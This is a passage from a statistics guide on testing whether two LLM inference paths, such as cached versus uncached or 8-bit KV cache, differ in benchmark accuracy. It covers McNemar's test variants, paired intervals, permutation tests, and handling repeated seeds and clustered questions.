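The stopping rule guards against testing repeatedly as results arrive and stopping at the first significant one. When there is no real difference, testing at the 5 percent threshold at five evenly spaced points in the data collection gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The rule should also cover what happens if money or time runs out. The plan for *Same Request, Different Answer* named a third engine, SGLang, as the first component to drop if computing funds ran short. Funds did run short, and the study dropped SGLang before collecting any data on it, so the results could not have influenced the choice.

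## Testing one accuracy gap with McNemar's test

Once both paths have a saved grade for every question, testing the gap takes a few lines of arithmetic. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging the difference between two percentages from the same sample. Medical researchers use the resulting test to compare patients before and after a treatment. Here, each benchmark question corresponds to a patient, and the two execution paths correspond to before and after.

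### The two-by-two table

The test starts from a count of how the two paths' grades agree and differ. Kübler and colleagues published these counts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they ran once normally and once with the cache and the attention computation in 8 bits:

| | Baseline wrong | Baseline right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache wrong | a = 13,512 | b = 1,241 | 14,753 |
| 8-bit cache right | c = 1,042 | d = 9,487 | 10,529 |
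| Total | 14,554 | 10,728 | 25,282 |

The baseline got b + d = 10,728 questions right, or 42.43 percent. The 8-bit path got c + d = 10,529 right, or 41.65 percent. When one accuracy is subtracted from the other, d cancels:

(b + d)/N − (c + d)/N = (b − c)/N = 199/25,282 = 0.79 points

This is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, so a positive number means the baseline is ahead. This form is convenient for checking whether a configuration that uses less compute has made the model less accurate.

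The counts a and d also drop out of the significance test, because a question that both paths get right, or both get wrong, gives no evidence about which path is more often right. Deleting all 22,999 such questions would not change b, c or the p-value, but it would raise the gap from 0.79 to 8.7 points, because the same 199-question difference would be divided by 2,283 instead of 25,282.

### Two ways to get a p-value

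If the two paths are right equally often, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. The 12 flips between recomputed and cached answers split 3 to 9. Twelve tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences, of which 220 contain exactly three heads, 66 contain two, 12 contain one and 1 contains none. The probability of three heads or fewer is therefore 299/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives the p-value of 0.146.

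A fair coin tossed 2,283 times gives 1,141.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 23.9. The 1,241 observed for the 8-bit cache is more than four standard deviations above that average. Kübler and colleagues report a probability of 1.7 in 100,000 for a result at least that high. SciPy's `binomtest(1241, 2283, 0.5, alternative="greater")` computes this probability.

McNemar's statistic reaches nearly the same answer without adding up thousands of terms:

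(b − c)²/(b + c) = 199²/2,283 = 17.35

If the two paths are equally good and there are enough flips, this number follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It then exceeds 3.84 5 percent of the time. A value of 17.35 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 3 in 100,000, close to double the exact one-sided p-value.

The square root of the statistic, (b − c)/√(b + c), is the number of standard errors between the observed gap and zero, here 4.16. The gap is (b − c)/N. If the paths are equally good, its standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is √(b + c)/N. Dividing the gap by this standard error cancels N.

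The test compares two configurations as they ran, so any difference between them can contribute to the gap. The vLLM bug that affected the A100 run also forced Kübler and colleagues to run the 8-bit path on one GPU for MATH, so the GPU count could explain part of the gap on MATH. Without MATH, the flips split 793 to 695, which still gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006.

### What happens if the pairing is ignored

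Both paths answer the same questions, but many people would test the gap as if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. The standard error of one accuracy p on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.31 points for each path here. For independent scores the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is 0.44 points. The gap is then 1.79 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. By the usual threshold, an analyst would conclude that the 8-bit cache had done no detectable harm.

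The paired calculation uses the variance of the per-question differences. Each difference is +1 for the b questions, −1 for the c questions and 0 for the rest, which leads to

standard error = √[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / √N = 0.19 points

The paired error is smaller because the two paths mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.81 between their grades. If the sample contains many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. The unpaired formula counts that shared change as noise in the gap.

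Halving the unpaired p-value to match the one-sided test in Kübler and colleagues gives 0.036, compared with 0.000017 for the paired test. The two-sided p-values are 0.07 and 0.00003. The unpaired test loses more power as flips become rarer. With accuracy near 50 percent, its standard error is about 2.2 times too large at a flip rate of 10 percent, and would be about six times too large at the 1.31 percent rate Kübler and colleagues found when they reran an identical command.

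Ignoring the pairing can also produce false alarms. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examined five tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms makes fewer errors. One simulation used two algorithms with the same overall error rate, each of which did worse on a different half of the data. The unpaired test declared a difference too often in some of these cases. With real algorithms, its false-alarm rate was acceptable but its power was low. The correlation between the two systems' errors explains both results. The gap varies more than the unpaired formula assumes when the systems fail on different questions, and less when they fail on the same ones. Two execution paths share their weights and fail on mostly the same questions, so the unpaired test's usual mistake is to miss a real bias.

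Dietterich compared five tests and concluded that only McNemar's had an acceptable false-alarm rate for algorithms that can run only once. Its main weakness in that setting is that it cannot measure how much results depend on the training data. This does not matter here because both configurations run the same trained weights.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

An accuracy gap can be significant even when the 95 percent confidence intervals around the two scores overlap, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can miss a real gap. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. The interval is 41.8 to 43.0 percent for the baseline and 41.0 to 42.3 percent for the 8-bit cache. These intervals overlap, but the paired test gives strong evidence that the gap is real.

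*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health surveys, explains that two independent samples can differ significantly even when their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The intervals stay apart only if the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, but independent errors partly cancel, so a somewhat smaller gap can be significant at the 5 percent level. If the intervals do not overlap, a formal test will find a difference at that level. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule, which takes overlap to mean no significant difference, among common false readings of confidence intervals.

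With paired data the shortcut goes wrong twice, since it also ignores the correlation. For the 8-bit comparison, the three methods need gaps of very different sizes:

| Method | Smallest gap it calls significant, two-sided (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals do not overlap | 1.22 |
| Unpaired test | 0.86 |
| Paired test | 0.37 |

The observed gap of 0.79 points exceeds only the last of these. A single interval around the gap can therefore show whether two paths differ, but a chart with an error bar on each score cannot.

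### Why a report has to include b and c

Just as the totals 453 and 459 could come from very different sets of flips, the two accuracies in the 8-bit comparison fix b − c at 199 but leave b + c open. The flips could number as few as 199, if the baseline won every one, or as many as 21,257, if the two paths never got the same question right. The same two accuracies are compatible with all of these p-values:

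| Flips (b + c) | Situation | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | Every flip favours the baseline | below 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 2,283 | What happened | 0.00003 |
| 12,321 | Success on one path is unrelated to success on the other | 0.07 |
| 21,257 | The paths never get the same question right | 0.17 |

The third row reproduces the answer of the unpaired test. Treating the scores as independent amounts to assuming 12,321 flips when there were 2,283.

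Someone who has only the accuracies must either assume a number of flips or use a cruder test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for testing evaluation results, compared nine models' published scores on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. No per-question grades were public, so the analysis used an unpaired test. Chandrahas describes the number of insignificant gaps as an upper bound, on the realistic assumption that the same questions tend to be hard for every model.

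The accuracies alone limit how large the p-value can be. This limit is useful when scores are very low, as in Chodavarapu and Xu's table, which omits b and c. Their smallest significant gap was for LLaMA-2 with top-p sampling, which scored 2.8 percent with the cache and 1.7 percent without, or about 98 and 60 correct answers in 3,500 runs. Each flip requires a correct answer on one of the paths, so there were at most about 158 flips. Even with that many flips and the least favourable rounding of the percentages, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.005, just below the threshold of 0.0056 for nine tests. The missing counts therefore cannot make the result non-significant, but it could still fail if the 3,500 runs are not independent observations.

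### Four versions of the test

The exact test and McNemar's statistic can give different results when there are few flips. Statisticians have added two more versions, and all four use only b and c.

- The **asymptotic** version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with the chi-squared distribution.
- The **continuity-corrected** version uses (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). The chi-squared curve is smooth but flips come in whole numbers, and subtracting one brings the result close to the exact test.
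- The **exact** version adds up coin-toss probabilities, as above.
- The **mid-p** version is the exact test with only half the probability of the observed split included. For the split of 3 to 9, it subtracts half of 220/4,096 from 299/4,096 and doubles the result, which gives 0.092 instead of 0.146.

The mid-p version exists because the exact test is stricter than its stated significance level. A fixed number of coin tosses can produce only certain p-values. With 12 flips, a split of 10 to 2 has a two-sided p-value of 0.039 and a split of 9 to 3 has 0.146, with nothing in between. A test at the 5 percent level therefore requires a split of at least 10 to 2, which gives it a false alarm rate of 3.9 percent. With other numbers of flips, the rate can be much further below 5 percent.

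Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive at the nominal 5 percent level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | none |
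| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |

The stricter versions have less power. To detect a gap of 25 points with 80 percent probability, the asymptotic version needed 42 pairs on average, the mid-p version 43, the exact version 49 and the continuity-corrected version 50. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version for general use, and the asymptotic version for anyone who can accept a false positive rate that often slightly exceeds 5 percent. They advise against ever using the other two.

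That advice is stronger than a comparison of execution paths needs. Whether the version matters depends on how many flips there are:

| b and c | Asymptotic | Continuity-corrected | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 (lung condition in 21 children, before and after a transplant) | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 3 and 9 (recomputed against cached answers, 500 questions) | 0.083 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
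| 453 and 395 (8-bit cache, 70-billion-parameter model) | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1,241 and 1,042 (8-bit cache, 8-billion-parameter model) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

All p-values in the table are two-sided. The first row is an example from Fagerland and colleagues, and the last two use the counts of Kübler and colleagues. All four versions of the test agree when there are thousands of flips, but they differ by nearly a factor of two when there are only a dozen. This is true however many questions the benchmark has, so a 500-question comparison with 12 flips is still a small sample.

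The exact version keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent for every possible number of flips, an advantage that the study of average rates does not show. The mid-p version keeps to 5 percent only on average over the possible numbers of flips. With exactly five flips, for example, it calls a 5-to-0 split significant, although two equally good paths produce such a split 6.25 percent of the time. The exact test suits a claim that others are likely to contest, or an automatic check that blocks a software release. The mid-p version suits small comparisons where missing a real bias would be a serious problem. The asymptotic formula is good enough for work on a pocket calculator with at least a few hundred flips. The continuity-corrected version has little use now that any laptop can run the exact test.

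Software often selects a version of the test without notifying the user. Chandrahas's library uses the exact test below 25 flips and the continuity-corrected test above that, both of which Fagerland and colleagues reject. The library's p-values will be somewhat too large when there are few flips, so it may miss a bias but is unlikely to indicate one that doesn't exist. Different versions can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, as they do for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the analysis plan should name one in advance.

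### Fewer than six flips

The exact test cannot reach significance with very few flips. The most extreme result, in which all n flips favour one path, has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 0.125 for four flips, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so an exact two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least six flips, and with only six, all must favour the same path. The mid-p and exact one-sided tests need at least five.

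Any correction for many comparisons raises this minimum. For nine tests, the threshold is 0.0056 and the minimum is nine flips in the same direction, because eight give a p-value of 0.0078.

*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (Gwozdz and Both, 2025) reports both a significant and a non-significant gap. It compares two different models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 28 questions about fire safety, in two languages and with four kinds of background material. In English without background material, nine questions flipped, meaning that one model got them right and the other got them wrong. All nine favoured GPT-4o-mini, so the p-value was 0.0039. In German with incomplete material, 12 questions flipped and split 8 to 4, so the p-value was 0.39 despite a gap of 14.3 percentage points. The paper gives no p-value where fewer than five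 questions flipped, which is a sensible rule, though five flips could not have brought the p-value below 0.05 either.

A comparison with few flips can still be informative. If only three of 5,000 questions flipped, the accuracy gap on that set is at most 0.06 percentage points. McNemar's test cannot determine which configuration is better, but the difference is too small for most users to care about. Unlike a p-value, a confidence interval for the gap shows how small it is.

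### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test checks for a difference between the paths in either direction. A one-sided test checks only whether one named path is worse, and its exact p-value is half the two-sided p-value when that path scores lower. Kübler and colleagues chose the one-sided test because they wanted to know whether an optimized model had degraded, and an optimized model that scores higher needs no action.

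That reasoning holds only if the analyst fixes the direction before seeing the results and is willing to treat a large gap in the other direction as no finding. An engineer deciding whether to release a quantized model can usually accept both conditions. Someone who looks at the scores first and then tests whether the lower one is worse has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent at a nominal 5 percent threshold.

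The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can determine whether a gap counts as significant. When Kübler and colleagues quantized the cache of Llama-3.3-70B to 8 bits, the model lost 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, with 453 answers changing from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. The one-sided exact p-value is 0.025, and they cite this as evidence that their method can detect a drop of 0.3 points. The two-sided exact p-value is 0.0502, just above the 0.05 threshold. Both p-values are correct, and the one-sided test is legitimate because quantization removes information and the concern about degradation came before the results, but the evidence is much weaker than for the smaller model.

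A two-sided test is right for comparing cached and uncached inference at the same precision, because there was no reason beforehand to expect either to be more accurate. A lower score with caching would have been as noteworthy as the higher scores that Chodavarapu and Xu reported.

### An interval for the gap

A confidence interval estimates the size of the loss, which the p-value of 0.00003 does not measure. The simplest one for a paired difference is the Wald interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 times its paired standard error. For the 8-bit cache on the smaller model, it runs from 0.42 to 1.16 points. The loss is real, but the data are not enough to determine whether it is closer to half a point or a full point.

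The Wald interval is unreliable when few questions flip, though it works with thousands of flips. If no question flipped, its standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, which wrongly suggests that the paths are certain to be identical. Gwozdz and Both report an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 for a condition in which both models answered all 28 questions correctly. They label their intervals as Newcombe intervals, which are a better method, but the numbers are those of the Wald formula.

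Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, calculated how often ten kinds of nominal 95 percent interval contain the true difference. Over 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, the Wald interval contained it 85.4 percent of the time on average, and almost never in the worst setting. In a second set of 1,000 settings, with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs but an expected 0.5 to 50 flips, its coverage still fell as low as 39.6 percent. Two nearly equivalent inference paths usually produce this combination of many pairs and few flips on a large benchmark.

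Newcombe recommends a method that he describes as simple and accurate. It first computes a separate interval for each path's accuracy, using a formula that stays within 0 and 100 percent. It then shrinks the correlation between the paths slightly, combines the two half-widths, and subtracts a term for that correlation. Its coverage averaged 96.7 percent across the 9,100 settings and never fell below 90.3 percent. The method needs all four counts, including a and d.

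Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, gives another interval that needs only b, c and N. It contains every value of the true difference that a test does not reject given the data. When the supposed difference is zero, this test is identical to the asymptotic version of McNemar's test. The interval therefore excludes zero exactly when that version gives a significant result, so a report that includes both will not contradict itself. The function `scoreci.mp` in the R package PropCIs computes the interval.

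If no question flips, both methods still give an interval of sensible width. Tango's formula is then simple:

± z²/(N + z²), with z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval

With 28 questions and no flips, the interval runs from −12.1 to +12.1 points, while the printed range is zero to zero. With 500 questions and no flips, it runs from −0.8 to +0.8 points.

The comparison of recomputed and cached answers lies in between, with 12 flips and a gap of 1.2 points in favour of the cache. Tango's interval runs from −0.19 to 2.86 points, and the Wald interval from −0.15 to 2.55. Both include zero, consistent with the p-values in the table above. Tango's interval also includes an advantage of nearly three points for the cache.

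### Scores that are not right or wrong

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no grade for each question. Some benchmarks instead give partial marks, for example for how closely a text matches a reference answer. Scores can also be fractional when the analyst samples several answers to each question from each configuration and averages the grades, so one question might score 0.75 under one configuration and 0.5 under the other.

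The paired permutation test handles such scores with the same idea as the coin tosses. It works in four steps:

1. For each question, subtract the other path's score from the baseline's, and average these differences over all questions.
2. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability, and average again. This simulates a world in which it makes no difference which path produced which score.
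3. Repeat the second step many times, m in all, and count how often the simulated average is at least as large as the real one. Call this count k.
4. The one-sided p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

Adding one to both numbers counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. With 100,000 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 100,000. For very small samples, a program can try every combination of signs instead of drawing at random, as the library by Chandrahas does for up to 12 questions.

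When grades are only right or wrong, each difference is +1, −1 or 0. Randomly assigning signs leaves the zeros unchanged and amounts to a coin toss for each nonzero difference, so the permutation test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test. Kübler and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data, where the two methods' p-values differed by less than 0.001.

It is tempting to turn partial scores into yes-or-no grades so that McNemar's test applies. Doing so discards information, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 then counts the same as a fall from 0.51 to 0.49. Kübler and colleagues measured the cost on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a score for how much of the answer's wording matches a correct reference. They compared three tests on two quantized versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, whose baseline scored 59.22 percent:

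| Model version | Average score | Permutation test | Grade "right" above 0.5, then McNemar | Count which path scored higher, then McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 55.26% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.21% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

All three tests detected both losses, but the test on yes-or-no grades barely detected the one-point loss. Counting which path scored higher worked nearly as well as the permutation test for the 8-bit weights, but much worse for the 4-bit weights.

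They also used the permutation test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its evaluation program runs each question 24 times, eight at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Averaging the 24 grades gives one score per question and path. An 8-bit cache lowered the average by 0.16 points, with a p-value of 0.39. Rerunning the baseline had raised the score by 0.47 points, so repetition alone can easily produce a change of 0.16. Cutting the model's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 6.96 points, and the p-value reached the minimum of 1 in 100,000.

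## Counting independent observations when questions and seeds repeat

McNemar's test treats flips as independent coin tosses. Chodavarapu and Xu's 3,500 pairs per condition came from 700 questions under five seeds, so the number of independent tosses among them depends on how much a new seed changes the answers.

Suppose a new seed changes nothing, so the data file contains every pair k times. The flip counts become kb and kc, and the statistic becomes

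(kb − kc)²/(kb + kc) = k²(b − c)²/[k(b + c)] = k × (b − c)²/(b + c)

Copying each pair k times leaves the accuracy gap unchanged, because N also grows by a factor of k, but it makes the statistic k times larger. The 3-to-9 split between recomputed and cached answers has a statistic of 3 and an asymptotic p-value of 0.083. With five copies of each pair, the statistic is 15 and the p-value is 0.0001. Kübler and colleagues likewise point out that enough reruns at temperature zero can make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding any evidence.

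Pseudoreplication is testing for an effect with data that lack true replicates, or whose replicates are not statistically independent. Hurlbert (1984) named the error in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* and found it in 27 percent of 176 published field experiments. A typical case is measuring many plants on one fertilised plot and counting each plant as a separate trial of the fertiliser. In a benchmark, the question corresponds to the plot and the seeds to the plants.

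### Greedy runs that should be copies

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, and Chodavarapu and Xu used deterministic settings. Their five greedy runs per question should therefore be copies of one run, though no rerun of the same configuration confirms this.

The published scores are consistent with greedy decoding giving the same answers under every seed. If the answers don't change between seeds, a score on 700 questions can change only in steps of 0.143 points, so about three in ten one-decimal percentages cannot occur. All six greedy scores in the results table can occur, but this is only weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about one time in eight. Among the twelve scores from random sampling, 1.2, 2.8 and 6.5 percent cannot occur, so the seeds must have changed some answers there.

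The table's only p-value, 0.43 for Gemma with greedy decoding, is another clue. On 700 questions, Gemma's scores of 1.9 and 2.1 percent correspond to 13 correct answers with the cache and 15 without, and the exact p-value for such a result cannot be below 0.5. If the two paths shared one correct answer, the flips split 12 to 14 and the p-value is 0.85. Five copies of that split give 60 to 70 and the published p-value of 0.43.

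The LLaMA-2 greedy scores, 3.3 percent with the cache and 2.0 percent without, correspond to 23 and 14 correct answers on 700 questions. The missing b and c depend only on how many questions both paths got right, which is between 0 and 14:

| Right on both paths | Right only with cache (c) | Right only without (b) | Exact p, 700 questions | Exact p, 3,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
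| 7 | 16 | 7 | 0.09 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 | below 0.0001 |
| 14 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 |

Counting all 3,500 pairs as independent makes the gap significant no matter how many questions both paths solved. Counting the 700 questions instead gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the cached path solved at least 10 of the 14 questions that the uncached path solved. To pass the threshold of 0.0056 for nine tests, it must have solved all 14. Unless it did, the "yes" in the significance column for this condition depends on treating copies as independent observations. The saved grades would quickly show how many of the 14 it solved.

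Copying cannot explain the Mistral result. Its greedy scores of 6.6 and 2.0 percent on 700 questions mean 46 correct answers for the cached path and 14 for the other. The exact p-value is about 0.00004 if the two paths had no correct answers in common, and smaller if they had any. Whatever the cause, the cached path's lead in that condition is far larger than chance would explain.

### What extra seeds add under random sampling

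With top-k and top-p sampling, the five runs can produce different answers because each uses a new seed. But their results are less independent than results from five separate questions, because if a problem is too hard for the model, the model will probably fail it under all five seeds.

Miller (2024) shows how much answering each question several times can reduce the variance of measured accuracy. Suppose the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 per question, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging K answers per question divides only the second part by K, which leaves (1 + 2/K)/3 of the original variance. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of answers removes more than two thirds.

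According to the formula, the variance with five answers per question is 47 percent of the variance with one. Asking 700 questions five times is therefore about as informative as asking 1,500 different questions once. Pooling the answers would count them as 3,500 independent observations, more than twice as many.

Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives it as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so five seeds per question give a design effect of 2.33, and the 3,500 observations are again equivalent to 1,500 independent ones. Under greedy decoding ρ is 1, so the design effect is 5 and the equivalent number is 700.

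In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the differences, not between the scores. Subtracting one path's grade from the other's mostly cancels the question's difficulty, so extra seeds can help more than they do when scoring one path alone. Wang measured both sources of noise for many pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributes more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference falls from about 8 points with one answer per question to between 2 and 4 points after averaging over many answers. Two execution paths of the same model should be even more alike than the models in most of these pairs, which is a good reason to run several seeds when users will get sampled answers.

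Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if it was below. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. Greedy decoding also measures a different way of using the model than sampling does.

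Another shortcut is to run the whole benchmark five times and report the spread of the five scores. This spread reflects only the randomness of the answers, so it is zero if inference is deterministic, however few questions there are. It also measures that randomness inefficiently. Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-toss answers each and estimated the randomness in two ways, from the five total scores and from the variation within each question. The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the other.

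### How much of the published result depends on the seeds

Nobody outside the study can calculate ρ for Chodavarapu and Xu's sampled runs, but the worst case is easy to bound. McNemar's statistic is lowest when the two paths never got the same question right under the same seed, because that produces the most flips. Grouping the five runs of each question can then divide the statistic by at most five, which happens when the seeds agree completely. The published percentages give these minimum values:

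| Condition | Every run counted as independent | Each question counted once |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, greedy | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-2, top-k | 34 | 6.9 |
| LLaMA-2, top-p | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, greedy | 85 | 17 |
| Mistral, top-k | 98 | 20 |
| Mistral, top-p | 49 | 9.7 |
| Gemma, greedy | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemma, top-k | 55 | 11 |
| Gemma, top-p | 30 | 6.1 |

A single test at the 5 percent level needs a statistic above 3.84, and the Bonferroni correction for nine tests raises that threshold to about 7.7. All three Mistral conditions and Gemma with top-k pass the stricter threshold even in the worst case. LLaMA-2 with top-k and Gemma with top-p are certain to pass 3.84 but could fail the stricter threshold. The remaining two LLaMA-2 conditions could fail both.

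The LLaMA-2 result with top-p is especially fragile. If the paths had no correct answers in common, a ρ of about 0.06 between the differences would make it non-significant after Bonferroni correction. Pseudoreplication therefore weakens the published results but doesn't overturn them, and the strongest remaining evidence comes from one model. Several conditions also use the same 700 questions, so they may not count as separate evidence.

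### Testing whole questions

All the remedies make the question, not the run, the unit of analysis. An invented example shows the difference. Two paths each answer 100 questions under five seeds, and on 93 questions every seed gets the same grade on both. The other seven look like this:

| Question | Right on the baseline (of 5) | Right on the other path (of 5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
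| 2 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The other path got 12 more answers right in 500 runs, a gap of 2.4 points. Suppose the seeds line up so that the runs contain only the 18 flips that these totals require, 15 in favour of the other path and 3 against. The tests then disagree sharply:

| Test | Unit | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
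| Exact McNemar test on all runs | run | 0.0075 |
| Sign-flip permutation test on question averages | question | 0.17 |
| McNemar's statistic adjusted for groups | question | 0.12 |
| Gap divided by its clustered standard error | question | 0.12 |

The pooled test is wrong because it counts question 1 as five separate successes, when all five may come from a single near-tie between two tokens early in the answer.

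The simplest remedy is to average each question's grades on each path and apply the permutation test for partial scores, so each random sign applies to all of a question's runs together. Only seven differences are nonzero, so there are 128 combinations of signs, and 22 of them give a total at least as far from zero as 12. The p-value is therefore 22/128, or 0.17. Kübler and colleagues recommend this test for repeated runs because its false-alarm rate holds at any sample size. When greedy runs are exact copies, averaging five identical grades returns the original grade, so the test is again the exact McNemar test on 700 questions.

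**An adjusted McNemar statistic.** Medical researchers meet the same problem when each patient contributes several paired answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with their relatives', used an adjustment by Durkalski and colleagues. With the same number of runs for every question, it reduces to

(sum of the question differences)² / (sum of the squared question differences)

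In the example, the adjusted statistic is 12²/60 = 2.4, compared with 12²/18 = 8 for the pooled runs. The adjustment exactly removes the effect of copying. With five copies and no overlap, the LLaMA-2 greedy condition has 23 questions with a difference of +5 and 14 with −5, so the statistic is 45²/(37 × 25) = 2.19, the same as for 700 single runs.

An interval for the gap needs a clustered standard error, which allows for the grouping of runs by question. Miller's formula takes the difference between the two grades in each run and subtracts the average difference. It sums the results within each question, squares those sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of runs. When runs of the same question tend to agree, their deviations add up before squaring and the error grows. When they are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is about the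 same as the pooled error, which treats all runs as independent. In the example, the clustered error is 1.5 points and the pooled error is 0.8, so the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 5.4 points instead of 0.7 to 4.1. Miller warns that the pooled error is inconsistent, meaning it would be wrong even with unlimited data.

**Resampling questions.** The bootstrap gives a similar interval through repeated sampling. A program draws 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap from every run of each drawn question on both paths. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would repeat the mistake of treating runs of the same question as independent. The function `cluster_ci` in the library by Chandrahas resamples whole groups in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for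 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for paraphrases, because several wordings of one question are no more independent than several seeds.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates the effect of interest together with the variation between groups. It suits comparisons of more than two configurations, or data in which some questions have more runs than others.

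In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted a mixed-effects regression to the grades of six models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects. In this regression, a grade is the sum of an overall average, effects of the model, subject and question, and leftover noise. The formula in the R package lme4 is `score ~ model + (1|subject) + (1|subject:question)`.

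The first regression left out the question term, so differences in difficulty between questions counted as noise. The standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to that of an unpaired test. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30 points, nearly the 1.28 of the paired test. For two models with one answer per question, the regression with the question term and the paired test are equivalent.

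When seeds repeat, the linear model needs a term for each combination of question and path, `(1|question:path)`, as well as the question term. The question term accounts for questions that are hard on both paths, but not for a question that one path happens to get right every time. A linear model with only a question term, fitted to the five greedy copies of the LLaMA-2 condition with no overlap, would put the gap 4.4 standard errors from zero. Counting each of the 700 questions once puts it at 1.5, and even the pooled McNemar test puts it at only 3.3. Exact copies should be dropped before fitting, because they leave no variation between runs for the model to estimate.

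Mandujano Reyes found that a statistical model fitted to weakly grouped right-or-wrong data can estimate the variation between groups as zero. The software then reports a "singular fit", and the result is an ordinary regression that ignores the grouping. Linear models only approximate yes-or-no grades, and the approximation is poor when both execution paths score 2 or 3 percent. A logistic mixed model, which predicts the odds of a correct answer, fits such data better. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a comparison of five language models on 100 orthodontic questions, used one to measure how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other, but compared the models with McNemar tests. For two execution paths, the permutation test on question averages is usually enough and needs fewer assumptions.

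### Questions that share a passage or a template

Questions can also depend on each other. Reading tests ask several questions about one text, and multilingual benchmarks translate one problem into many languages. Miller calculated the standard error of a model's score with and without allowing for these groups, using Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Worth about this many independent questions |
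|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

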